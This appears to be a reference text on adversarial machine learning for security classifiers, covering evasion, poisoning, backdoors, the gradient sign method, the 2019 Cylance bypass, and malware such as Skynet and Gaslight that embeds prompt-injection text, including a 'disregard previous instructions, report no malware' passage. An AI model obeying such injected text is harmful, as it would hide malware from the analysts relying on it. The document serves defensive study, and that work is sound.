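# Attacks on image recognition and attacks seen in cyber security: the gap between them and how to forecast what arrives next

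## Attacks on machine learning in images and in security

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. Its best-known results come from image recognition, where researchers can make a model misidentify an object it had identified correctly by changing the photograph too slightly for any viewer to notice. Computer security relies on the same kind of model to label files, messages, web pages, network traffic or people as harmful or harmless, or as authorised or not. Models used for this purpose are called security classifiers.

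Researchers have found many ways to fool, corrupt, copy and slow down image classifiers. There are far fewer public records of criminals using the same techniques against malware detectors or spam filters. The techniques may not work well outside images, attackers may have easier options, or attackers may be using the techniques without anyone noticing. Each explanation leads to a different forecast of what defenders will face next.

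### What a classifier does

A classifier is a model f that takes an input x and returns a label f(x). It works on features, which are measured properties of the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, the words in an email or the functions that a program calls.

In *Wild Patterns*, a conference talk on twenty years of the field, Biggio (2025) works through a spam filter small enough to check by hand. The filter gives each word a weight: +2 for "start", +1 each for "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", −3 for "university" and −4 for "campus". It adds up the weights of the words in a message and labels the message spam if the total is above zero. A stock-market advertisement containing the first five of these words scores +6, so the filter blocks it.

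A training program sets these weights. It goes through labelled examples, measures how wrong the model's current answers are (this number is the loss), and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the loss, repeating this many times. A deep neural network is trained in the same general way, but it has far more weights, in many layers, and a person can no longer tell what any one of them is for.

### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors, extraction and sponge examples

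The spammer in Biggio's example changes "Start" to "St4rt" and "bang" to "b4ng", which the filter does not recognise, and adds the word "campus" at the end. The total is now 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the message goes through. This is evasion, which means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives the wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the standard image case, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a faint pattern is added. An evasion attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's parameters, and black-box if the attacker can at most see its outputs.

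In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts earlier, corrupting the model by inserting or relabelling training data. Suppose a toy model separates day photographs from night photographs by brightness, with its dividing line halfway between the two groups' averages. If ten night pictures average 20 and ten day pictures average 80, the line is at 50. An attacker then adds ten pictures of brightness 80 labelled "night". The night average rises to 50, the line moves to 65, and the model now labels a daytime picture of brightness 60 as night.

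A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted in training, that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger is present. Biggio and Roli (2017), in their survey *Wild Patterns*, give the example of a road-sign model that reads a stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed-limit sign. The model reads stop signs without the trigger correctly, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. In one attack they describe, the attacker publishes a corrupted ready-made model and waits for others to build it into their own systems.

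Model extraction means copying a model, or learning its parameters, from its answers to queries or from physical traces such as timing. Suppose an image model multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant and returns the raw score. The score for an all-black picture reveals the constant, and the score for a picture with a single lit pixel then reveals that pixel's weight. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, 785 queries recover the whole model. Real networks are too complex for this algebra, but an attacker can still collect a network's answers to many pictures and train an imitation on them.

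A sponge example is an input built to make a model use far more time or energy than usual. Some hardware saves time or energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an ordinary photograph leaves many of a network's internal values at zero. A sponge image keeps as many of these values as possible above zero, so the hardware can skip few multiplications, but the model may still label the image correctly.

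Biggio and Roli arrange attacks in a grid by what the attacker can change (test data or training data) and by the attacker's goal. The goal may be to cause particular errors while the system otherwise keeps running, to make the system unusable for its legitimate users, or to obtain confidential information. In 2017 the cell for attacks that disable a system through test data alone was empty, but in the version Biggio showed in 2025 it contains sponge attacks.

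### The evasion problem and the gradient sign step

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a survey that its journal published in 2021, state the general problem of evasion in one line. Start from an input x that the model labels correctly, and find the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) ≠ f(x), with x + r in D.

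D is the set of valid inputs. An altered image is easy to keep within D, because any grid of pixel values in the allowed range is a valid image. In an ordinary 8-bit image that range is 0 to 255, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the attacker's program clips any value outside it. Changes to a program or a network packet are more restricted, since one changed instruction can stop a program from working.

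Researchers also need a way to measure r. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, list the usual choices: the largest change to any single feature, the number of features changed, or the straight-line distance between the old input and the new. Image researchers wanted r to be small so that people could not see the changes. Biggio and Roli object that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works, and will use any larger change the situation allows to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. A spammer, for example, needs a readable message, but it matters little whether it differs from the previous one by three words or thirty.

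How does anyone find r? For the toy spam filter, by looking at the weights. For a neural network the attacker uses the gradient, the direction in which changing the input changes the model's output fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to one step, the fast gradient sign method:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number. The attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up where the sign is plus and down where it is minus. If the gradient for three pixels is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) and ε is 2, then r is (+2, −2, +2). This increases the loss for the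 correct label, so the model gets worse at giving that label. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label changes the pixels to reduce the loss for that label instead.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such tiny steps add up. In a model that sums weighted pixels, changing a pixel by ε shifts the score by ε times the size of that pixel's weight. Each change has the same sign as its weight, so all the shifts go in the same direction. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. If ε is 0.01 and m is 0.5, ten pixels shift the score by 0.05 and ten thousand shift it by 50. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near a given input they behave enough like one for the same arithmetic to hold. Theorists have since offered other explanations,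 and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites several of them.

The attack raised the error rate of a simple model for distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Both experiments used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this size by arguing that the digits are nearly pure black and white and people still read them easily. A much smaller change is enough on colour photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network identifies a robin with 98.23% confidence but no longer recognises it after a gradient sign step of at most 4 parts in 255 per pixel.

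The formula needs the gradient, so in its plain form it is a white-box attack. An attacker without the gradient can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already found that a perturbation made for one network could also fool a second network trained on different pictures.

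### The classifiers that guard computers

Malware detectors classify programs and documents as harmful or harmless. Some use static analysis, which examines a file without running it, and others use dynamic analysis, which records what a program does as it runs. Biggio's talk covers two static detectors that researchers often attack. Drebin, which detects Android malware, extracts features from an app's code and adds up their weights, much as the toy spam filter does. MalConv, a deep network for Windows programs, takes the file's raw bytes as input.

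Spam filters work on the text of a message and sometimes on attached pictures. Phishing detectors look for web pages that imitate a bank or a login screen to steal passwords. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some of these detectors combine the page's address with properties of its server. Identity checks compare a face, voice or fingerprint with a stored record. This is where the two fields overlap, because a face recogniser is both an image classifier and a security control.

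Network intrusion detection is the least like image recognition, since many systems have no examples of the attacks they must catch and can only model normal behaviour. Zizzo and colleagues built a small detector from recorded data of a water-treatment test plant. A neural network learned to predict the next readings of a tank's flow and level sensors, and the system raised an alarm when the accumulated gap between predictions and readings passed a threshold. It caught an attack that overflowed the tank. Zizzo and colleagues then used full knowledge of the model and the plant to alter the valve and pump signals sent to the detector, and the accumulated gap stayed below the threshold throughout. They called the work preliminary and said they had assumed a very strong attacker.

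### Spam came first

Security researchers were studying attacks on machine learning years before 2014, the date often given for the first such attacks, on images. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call that starting date a widespread misconception, and Biggio and Roli had made the same complaint nine years earlier. Matsumoto and colleagues had already fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers before Dalvi and colleagues showed, in 2004, that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a spam filter that adds up word weights. Lowd and Meek followed with their study of "good words", innocent words that lower an email's spam score. By 2006 Barreno and colleagues had sorted attacks on learning systems into those at training time and those at test time, a division researchers still use.

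Spammers developed ways to evade filters independently of these papers. They misspelled suspicious words and padded messages with harmless ones. According to Biggio and Roli, in 2005 they began to put the whole text in an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. The spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat the extraction. The first people to perturb images at scale to beat an automated filter may well have been criminals working without access to gradients.

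The gradient attack also came out of security. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack succeeded about half the time against a linear version of the detector, but on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear version, which did more than add up weights. They tentatively concluded that nonlinearity protects against evasion. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues easily evaded nonlinear PDF detectors by following the gradient, which showed that the earlier attack had failed because it was poorly chosen. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this was the first demonstration that optimisation could evade learning algorithms, and it came before the work on deep image networks.

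Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness a few months later. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to understand what an image network had learned and was not thinking about attackers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer, expecting the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. That result led to a surge of research, and within a few years Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers from the previous two years alone.

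Most of the growth in research on attacks against machine learning has been in images. Rosenberg and colleagues found this odd, since with few exceptions computer vision has "no real adversary", while many people in security stand to make money if a malicious file evades detection. They explain that image recognition is a popular research topic anyway, and that an attack that produces working malware is much harder to build than one that produces an image. Zizzo and colleagues saw the same imbalance in 2019, and as late as 2026 Tekeste and colleagues acknowledged that research on images and language had largely shaped their own classification of attacks.

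The observation holds up, but it is based on a count of papers, which is weak evidence of what criminals do. "No real adversary" is also too strong where the image model itself controls access, as in face recognition.

### Four stages from laboratory to real attack

The scale below separates the kinds of evidence. It is this reference's own, not a published standard. Its example is the trick from the toy filter, adding the word "campus" to an advertisement.

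| Stage | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A laboratory model errs on altered feature values | Researchers change the word counts in a data file, and their own filter's score falls below zero |
| 2 | A laboratory model errs on a working file, packet, page or object (an end-to-end attack) | Researchers write an actual email that still sells the stock, and their own filter passes it |
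| 3 | Researchers get past a deployed product | The same email reaches an inbox at a commercial mail provider |
| 4 | A real attacker has used the technique, and someone has documented it | An investigator traces a spam campaign that relied on the trick |

In the chapters that follow, a technique "arrives" when it reaches stage 4. The stages rank evidence, and a technique can skip some of them. Spammers, for example, used misspellings daily whether or not anyone had tested the method in a laboratory. A technique has a separate stage for each type of target, so it can be at stage 3 against malware detectors and at stage 1 against intrusion detection.

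The nearest published scale comes from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of "technique maturity". A technique is "feasible" if it works in research, "demonstrated" if it works in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by testers) or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these levels. "Realized" closely matches stage 4, and "demonstrated" roughly covers stage 3. "Feasible" combines stages 1 and 2, but Rosenberg and colleagues locate the main difficulty of moving an attack from images to security in the step between those two stages.

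The claim that adversarial attacks have "reached security" is vague without a scale like this one. Zizzo and colleagues' attack on a water tank is at stage 1, since it consisted of altering numbers in a recording. An attack in Biggio's talk is at stage 2, since it evades MalConv by adding a few padding bytes to a Windows program. According to the talk, a related method that injects sections of harmless files into malware also got past some commercial products on VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through many vendors' scanners. That method is at stage 3 if the site's scanners are accepted as substitutes for the products that customers run. If image spam counts, attacks have been at stage 4 since about 2005, though image spam did not come from the gradient methods that most people have in mind when they make the claim.

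## How to tell whether an attack has been used by real attackers

To place a reported attack in one of the four stages, a reader needs to know who carried it out, what system they attacked, what they intended, what method they used, and who confirmed it. Many reports of attacks on machine learning give only two or three of these details.

### Five questions about a reported attack

The first thing to check is who carried out the attack, because this separates stage 4 from stage 3. A bypass by researchers stays at stage 3, however badly the product failed. Sometimes nobody knows who was responsible, as when an anonymous user uploads a strange file to a public scanning site, and the entry is then "unknown".

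The next thing to check is the system that was attacked, which distinguishes the two laboratory stages from the later two. Products usually combine a machine learning model with other defences, so an attack that fools the model may still fail against the product.

Intent is harder to establish. Suppose a phishing detector trained on fake bank pages classifies a fake parcel-delivery page as harmless. The criminal who built the page may never have thought about the detector. In that case the mistake is not evasion, because nobody altered an input to cause it. Accidents can also look like poisoning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a practitioner's account of a malware detection model that was skewed by too many samples from one malware family and performed worse than its predecessor. This looked like a poisoning attack, but a badly configured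 filter had caused it.

The method matters because "adversarial attack" can mean anything from a misspelled word to a gradient calculation. A prediction that criminals will use gradients should not count as correct if they only misspell a word such as "start". However, the altered file alone may not reveal the method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose which changes to try, but also points out that an attacker could run much the same search by picking changes at random and keeping the best.

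Finally, someone has to confirm the attack. The best confirmation comes from a party that would rather deny it, such as the vendor of the attacked product. Articles that all repeat one company's announcement count as a single source.

Stage 4 requires use by a real attacker, so a failed attempt still counts. But failed and successful attacks have very different consequences for defenders, so each stage 4 entry needs a note saying that the attack succeeded, that it failed, or that nobody has checked.

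### What the incident databases record

The largest public collection is the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains with contributions from volunteers. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). An incident in the database is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. The paper's examples, all of which could happen without an attacker, are a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a crash, and a face recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest.

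That definition makes the database a poor way to count attacks on security classifiers. If malware evades a scanner and thieves steal a company's data, newspapers will report a data theft, and few people will think to file it as harm by an AI system. Deliberate attacks are also hard to search for. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly every entry gives a date, a deployer and a harmed party, but that contributors fill in optional fields, such as the attacker's intent, inconsistently. An entry can lead an investigator to a real attack, but finding no entry is only weak evidence that no attack happened, because the database would often miss attacks of this kind.

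MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is closer to what is needed, because it separates exercises, in which researchers or testers attack a system, from incidents. The label still needs checking against the original report, since an "incident" may be a prototype that harmed nobody. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, labels the 2019 bypass of the Cylance antivirus product an "Exercise" (*Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*). It labels *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection* an "Incident", although the attacker is unknown and the prompt injection failed on the models that researchers tried.

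Totals from these catalogues can mislead for the same reason. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis that counted 500 adversarial attacks in an ATLAS dataset, and another that found 89 "real-world" attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. ATLAS includes exercises, so neither total can be treated as a count of crimes until someone has sorted the entries.

Combining collections can also lead to counting the same event twice. The AI Vulnerability Database, a smaller open-source collection, had 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on its public site when Krawczyk and colleagues looked. One of its entries, AVID (2023), describes the Cylance bypass as an "Adversarial Example" and gives ATLAS as its origin, so the same event appears in both collections.

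Researchers who start from incidents find that details are missing. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines published reports with newly collected cases, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many stemmed from neglect of ordinary good practice in security and privacy. Published accounts tended to leave out crucial information about the company and the AI application, which prevented a thorough study of the attackers' motives. *Position* (2024) proposes a standard, machine-readable form for reporting AI security incidents that would link to existing databases. If organisations adopted such a form and it had a field for intent, later searches would be more useful.

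### Threat reports and surveys

The threat reports that security companies publish on malware they have analysed are the most direct public evidence of what attackers do. The evidence is stronger when the company also publishes a fingerprint of the file, because other analysts can then find the same sample and check the claims. A company can attribute malware to a known group by comparing it with earlier samples. These companies also sell protection against the threats they describe, but their research reports are usually more careful than their advertising.

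A vulnerability notice from a government agency or publicly funded centre confirms that a product had a weakness and records what the vendor did about it. This is good evidence for stage 3, but it doesn't show that a criminal ever exploited the weakness.

Surveys can uncover attacks that companies never made public. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but when asked what had happened, only five (3.6% of the whole sample) described an attack on machine learning. Of the other 19, nine gave no usable description, six described data breaches, and four described other security problems, such as thieves using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

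Only two of those five cases, one of evasion and one of poisoning, look like deliberate attacks, and neither involved a security classifier. In the evasion case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In the poisoning case, workers at a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. The other two evasion cases concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other poisoning case was too vague to assess.

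The most relevant evidence in the survey came from an answer to a different question. A participant reported watching users submit comments to find out which ones set off the company's abuse and spam filters, then share the results so that others could get past them. This is black-box probing of a deployed security classifier by real people trying to evade it. The account comes from one anonymous respondent and nobody has confirmed it, so it is only a lead.

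The sample also has weaknesses. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and only 10.8% of participants worked in IT security, where attacks on security classifiers would show up. They also asked about an invented attack, in which training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it, which suggests that concern is a poor guide to which attacks are happening.

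In a later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked mostly about the opportunity for attacks. An outsider could access both the model and its inputs, as white-box evasion requires, in 4.1% of cases. The share was 34.6% when access to the model was not required. Grosse and colleagues suggest that such limited access may help explain why so few incidents have come to light. The figures cover all kinds of industry, and only 13.7% of the participants' companies were in cyber security, so they do not show how exposed malware detectors are in particular.

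A newer study adds little on this point. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through posters at a 2023 conference and a university message board for alumni. They asked about education and work experience, models used, concern about attacks, and any security or privacy problems in past projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, four saw security problems in generative adversarial networks, a type of model that only one of them had used. These answers show what professionals believe about a technology, but counting incidents would need a larger sample and detailed accounts of particular events.

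### The Cylance bypass of 2019

In their 2021 survey, Rosenberg and colleagues call the Cylance bypass an attack "in the wild". That is accurate only in the sense that the product was protecting real customers at the time. The attackers were two security researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian firm.

Skylight published "Cylance, I Kill You!" on 18 July 2019. According to SC Media, the researchers studied the product's engine and model and found that it was biased in favour of a popular video game. Cylance's programmers had apparently put some of the game's files on a list of safe programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers copied pieces of text from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files. The added text worked like the word "campus" in the toy spam filter, pulling the total score towards "harmless" without changing the harmful part of the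 file.

SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the disclosure as saying that this worked on all of the ten leading malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. One of the researchers told the publication that the analysis, bypass and blog post took about a week in total. They did not warn the vendor first, because they did not consider the weakness a software vulnerability. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticised them for breaking with the field's usual practice.

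BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, accepted that the bypass was real but disputed its extent. In a statement that survives in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, it said that one of the product's anti-malware components could be bypassed "in certain circumstances", and denied that the bypass was universal. This qualification is substantial because Skylight's success rates measure how often the model's verdict changed, and the product's other components might still have stopped some of those files on a customer's computer. In a notice for the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software vulnerabilities, Jonathan Spring credited Skylight and recorded that Cylance acknowledged and patched the problem on 21 July. In its own post on the fix, BlackBerry (2019) presented such work as routine, since its models need periodic retraining.

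This case is unusually well documented. Named researchers attacked a commercial product to expose a weakness, using text copied from a harmless program, and the vendor confirmed the result. The technique was therefore at stage 3 against malware detectors by July 2019. Counting it as stage 4 would distort any forecast made in 2021, because the forecaster would assume that criminals were already using it.

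A criminal could have copied the trick in the days before the patch, and the evidence would be easy to recognise. An investigator could search archives of malware from that summer for files with text from the game attached to the end. Finding such a file in a real campaign would move the technique to stage 4.

### Nine thousand phishing pages

In July 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented survey results on machine learning security at a research seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany. Several attendees from industry all responded, "Real attackers guess." A week later, two researchers began to ask whether real attackers compute gradients. This led to a joint project between universities and companies, published as *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023).

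They first searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. Because of what the database records, this was weak evidence, so they looked for more direct evidence of what attackers do. A well-known security company gave them data from a deep-learning phishing detector that it ran for customers. The detector gave each page a score, and in July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages scored so close to the line between "phishing" and "harmless" that human experts had to examine them.

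The researchers went through the pages by hand, looking for what had confused the detector. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They then examined a small subset of the remaining pages. The website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 of these "evasive" pages for others to check. The pages used tricks that had been familiar for decades and could still get past a modern detector.

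This study is much stronger evidence than a database search because the pages came from real criminals, the detector was a working product, and industry specialists helped with the sorting. It supports stage 4 against phishing detectors for evasion by old, simple tricks, but not for the pages unlike the training data, since a page can be new to a detector without anyone having designed it to be.

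The evidence is weaker on whether attackers use gradients. The sample contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain. If a page were built to make the model confidently wrong, as Biggio and Roli expect of a real attacker, the detector would label it harmless with high confidence and no human would review it. The sample could therefore have included clumsy or partly successful gradient attacks, but it would have missed the best ones. The study also covered only one month at one company, and a screenshot cannot show what software the page's author used.

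Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged part of this. Their paper's title states the claim as fact, but they ended their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The abstract makes the more defensible claim that abundant evidence shows attackers using simple tactics, which can be true even if a few attackers also use advanced ones.

Later papers have repeated the negative finding without adding to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It gives reasons to expect this, such as attackers' lack of access to the deployed model, but reports no new search for cases. A claim that no attack has occurred needs the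 same checking as a claim that one has, and the search behind this one dates from 2022.

Wording can also make the evidence of real use look stronger than it is. Apruzzese, Conti and Wang tested whether adversarial phishing pages fool people, using 470 participants, and they refer to analyses of "real-world adversarial phishing webpages". The phrase is fair under the broad definition of an adversarial example, but a reader who associates "adversarial" with gradient-based attacks could easily take it as proof that criminals have adopted them.

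### Text aimed at AI-based scanners

Some analysts give suspicious files to large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, and ask for a summary or a verdict. A language model receives its instructions and the file as one stream of text, so an attacker can put sentences inside a program in the hope that the model will treat them as instructions. This is called prompt injection. A model used to decide whether a file is harmful is a security classifier, and the injected sentences are an attempt to evade it or stop it from working.

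Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports an early example. In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program, which its author had named Skynet, to VirusTotal. It contained a passage telling any AI model to disregard its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point's researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models ignored the passage and continued the analysis.

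Skynet also looked unfinished. It set up resources that it never used, and it displayed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to the attacker, as working data-stealing malware would. The researchers thought it might be an isolated component or an experiment, and said they could only speculate about the author's motives. Check Point's promotional article, *AI Evasion*, makes a stronger claim. It presents Skynet as the first known malware designed to trick AI-based security tools, though it does mention that the attempt failed. On the evidence in the research report, Skynet doesn't establish stage 4, because nobody knows who made it or whether the author ever used it against a victim.

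The evidence from 2026 is stronger. In June, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a program for Apple computers that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials, full disks and failed operations, laid out to imitate how an automated analysis tool might pass data to its language model. SentinelLABS concluded that the messages were meant to make the model respond as if its own session were breaking down, and so cut the analysis short or refuse to continue.

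SentinelLABS assessed with high confidence that the program belongs to a group of malware aligned with North Korea, partly because Apple's built-in scanner detects it under a family of signatures that the company associates with North Korean activity. The messages have no other use in the program, so the intent is plain. This supports stage 4 for prompt injection against AI-based malware analysis, though the attribution comes from one private company.

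The entry for Gaslight should read "used, effect unknown", because SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and reported no test of its messages against a language model. No static scanner on VirusTotal had detected the file when the report appeared, but this does not show that the messages worked, because they targeted language models, not conventional scanners.

The public incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, soon had an entry on the malware, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), with a summary written by AI. According to the summary, the malware manipulates AI tools and causes them to misinterpret or abort their analysis, which enables data theft. But SentinelLABS had described only what the messages were meant to do. A researcher who relied on the summary would record a successful attack that nobody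 has demonstrated.

Attackers have also put similar text in code they spread through software packages, the ready-made components that programmers build into their own products. SentinelLABS mentions a package attack called Hades, documented by the security company Socket, in which the data-stealing code opened with a fake header meant to confuse AI-assisted analysis. It also mentions leaked code from another package attack, Shai-Hulud, which contained a string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code assistant from examining it. These cases suggest that several attackers have had the same idea, but SentinelLABS mentions them only in passing and reports no test results.

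The attackers wrote ordinary sentences by hand, much as spammers once added harmless words to their messages. None of this came from the gradient attacks on images. Because of Gaslight, a forecast that "adversarial attacks" would reach malware analysis by 2026 could be counted as correct, but a forecast about gradients could not.

### Does successful evasion leave a trace?

Attackers may already be using advanced methods without anyone noticing. A fooled scanner raises no alarm, and a victim who discovers the theft months later may have no reason to check what score the scanner gave the file. A vendor that does investigate has little to gain from announcing that its model failed. If this is right, the public record consists mainly of failed attacks, and the absence of gradient-based attacks from it is not evidence that attackers don't use them.

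An attack that evades a classifier raises no alarm there, as the argument says, but it still leaves a file that defenders can find. They often find malware in other ways, such as through a victim's complaint, a suspicious network connection or another company's scanner. SentinelLABS, for example, noticed Gaslight because of an update to Apple's scanner, although no static scanner on VirusTotal had flagged it. Once investigators have the file, they can examine why the classifier passed it.

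One test is to remove the suspicious part of a message or file and score it again. The spam message in the earlier example scored −1 and got through. Without the word "campus" it scores +3 and the filter blocks it, so the added word caused the evasion. This doesn't establish intent, since a single message might mention a campus for innocent reasons, but that explanation is hard to believe if thousands of stock-market advertisements from the same sender end with "campus". The equivalent for malware is a block of data that does nothing when the program runs, changes the classifier's verdict, and recurs across otherwise unrelated files. To run this test, a vendor needs to keep old versions of its model and the scores they gave at the time.

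Attempts can leave traces too. An attacker who tests many versions of a file against a scanner may leave a series of near-identical submissions in the scanner's logs, with scores that move gradually towards "harmless". The users who probed comment filters in the survey by Grosse and colleagues were discovered this way. False reports meant to poison a spam filter stay in the mail provider's records, and anyone can examine an altered image on social media until someone deletes it.

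Proof that attackers used gradients would probably have to come from the attackers themselves. Random search can produce files like those from a gradient method, so even a perfect record of the files might leave the question open. The attack's source code, a substitute model on a seized computer, or messages in which the attackers discuss their methods would settle it. Such material sometimes becomes public, as the Shai-Hulud code did when it leaked. If investigators kept seizing the tools of groups known for evading classifiers and never found any such evidence, the case that attackers don't use gradients would be much stronger than it is now.

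The current lack of public reports is stronger evidence that an attack is rare or unused if each successful use is likely to be reported. Suppose each successful attack has a probability p of producing a public report, independently of the others. The probability that N attacks produce no report is then (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, ten attacks would produce no report about 60% of the time, but a hundred would do so only 0.6% of the time. If p is 1%, a hundred attacks would still produce no report 37% of the time, and it would take about a thousand to make a lack of reports very unlikely.

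So the lack of reports is decent evidence against widespread use of gradient attacks but poor evidence against occasional use. How common the attacks could be without being reported depends on p, which nobody has measured. Grosse and colleagues asked about something close to p in their 2023 survey, where practitioners rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers formed a bell curve centred on 50, as if most people had no idea, and they left the question out of their analysis.

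## Turning altered pixels into evasive malware and network traffic

Attacks from image research may be rare in security because many of them don't work there. The gradient sign step produces a new list of numbers. For a picture, those numbers are the pixels, so the attacker only has to save them as an image. A malware author who runs the same calculation on a detector's features still has to build a program that has the new features and does the same harm as before.

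### A malware detector with four features

Suppose a detector checks a program for four properties and gives each the value 1 if the program has it and 0 if it doesn't. Property a is code that encrypts many files at once, b is code that deletes backups, c is a help menu and d is support for printing. The score is

0.9a + 0.6b − 0.4c − 0.3d − 0.5,

and the detector labels the program harmful if the score is above 0. A piece of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, has a and b but neither c nor d. Its input is (1, 1, 0, 0) and its score is 1.0.

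An attacker who treats this input like a picture shifts every feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. All four features are now 0.5, so the score is 0.45 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.1. The detector labels the input harmless, so a researcher who stops here can report a successful attack.

No program matches the input that evaded the detector, because a program can't contain half a help menu. The attacker also can't remove a or b, because the ransomware needs both. The attacker can only add the whole help menu and the printing code, which lowers the score to 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3, which the detector still classifies as harmful.

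This failure depends on the detector's weights. If the attacker could add a fifth property with a weight of −0.4, the score would fall to −0.1 and the ransomware would get through. The Cylance bypass worked because the product's detector used a property of this kind, the text from a video game.

### Why files and packets are harder to alter than pictures

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the need to keep malware working may be the main difference between image recognition and cyber security. A change can alter what a program does without crashing it, as when a call to WriteFile, which saves data, is replaced with a call to ReadFile. Attackers therefore need a separate method for changing each type of feature without breaking the malware.

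Many security features are also discrete, meaning they take separate values with nothing in between. A pixel can be made slightly darker, but the Windows function WriteFile has no slightly different version. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether its nearest neighbour would be ReadFile, a different operation on the same medium, or RegSetValueEx, a similar operation that writes to the Windows settings database instead of a file. Neither is obviously right, so the ε of the gradient sign method has no clear meaning here.

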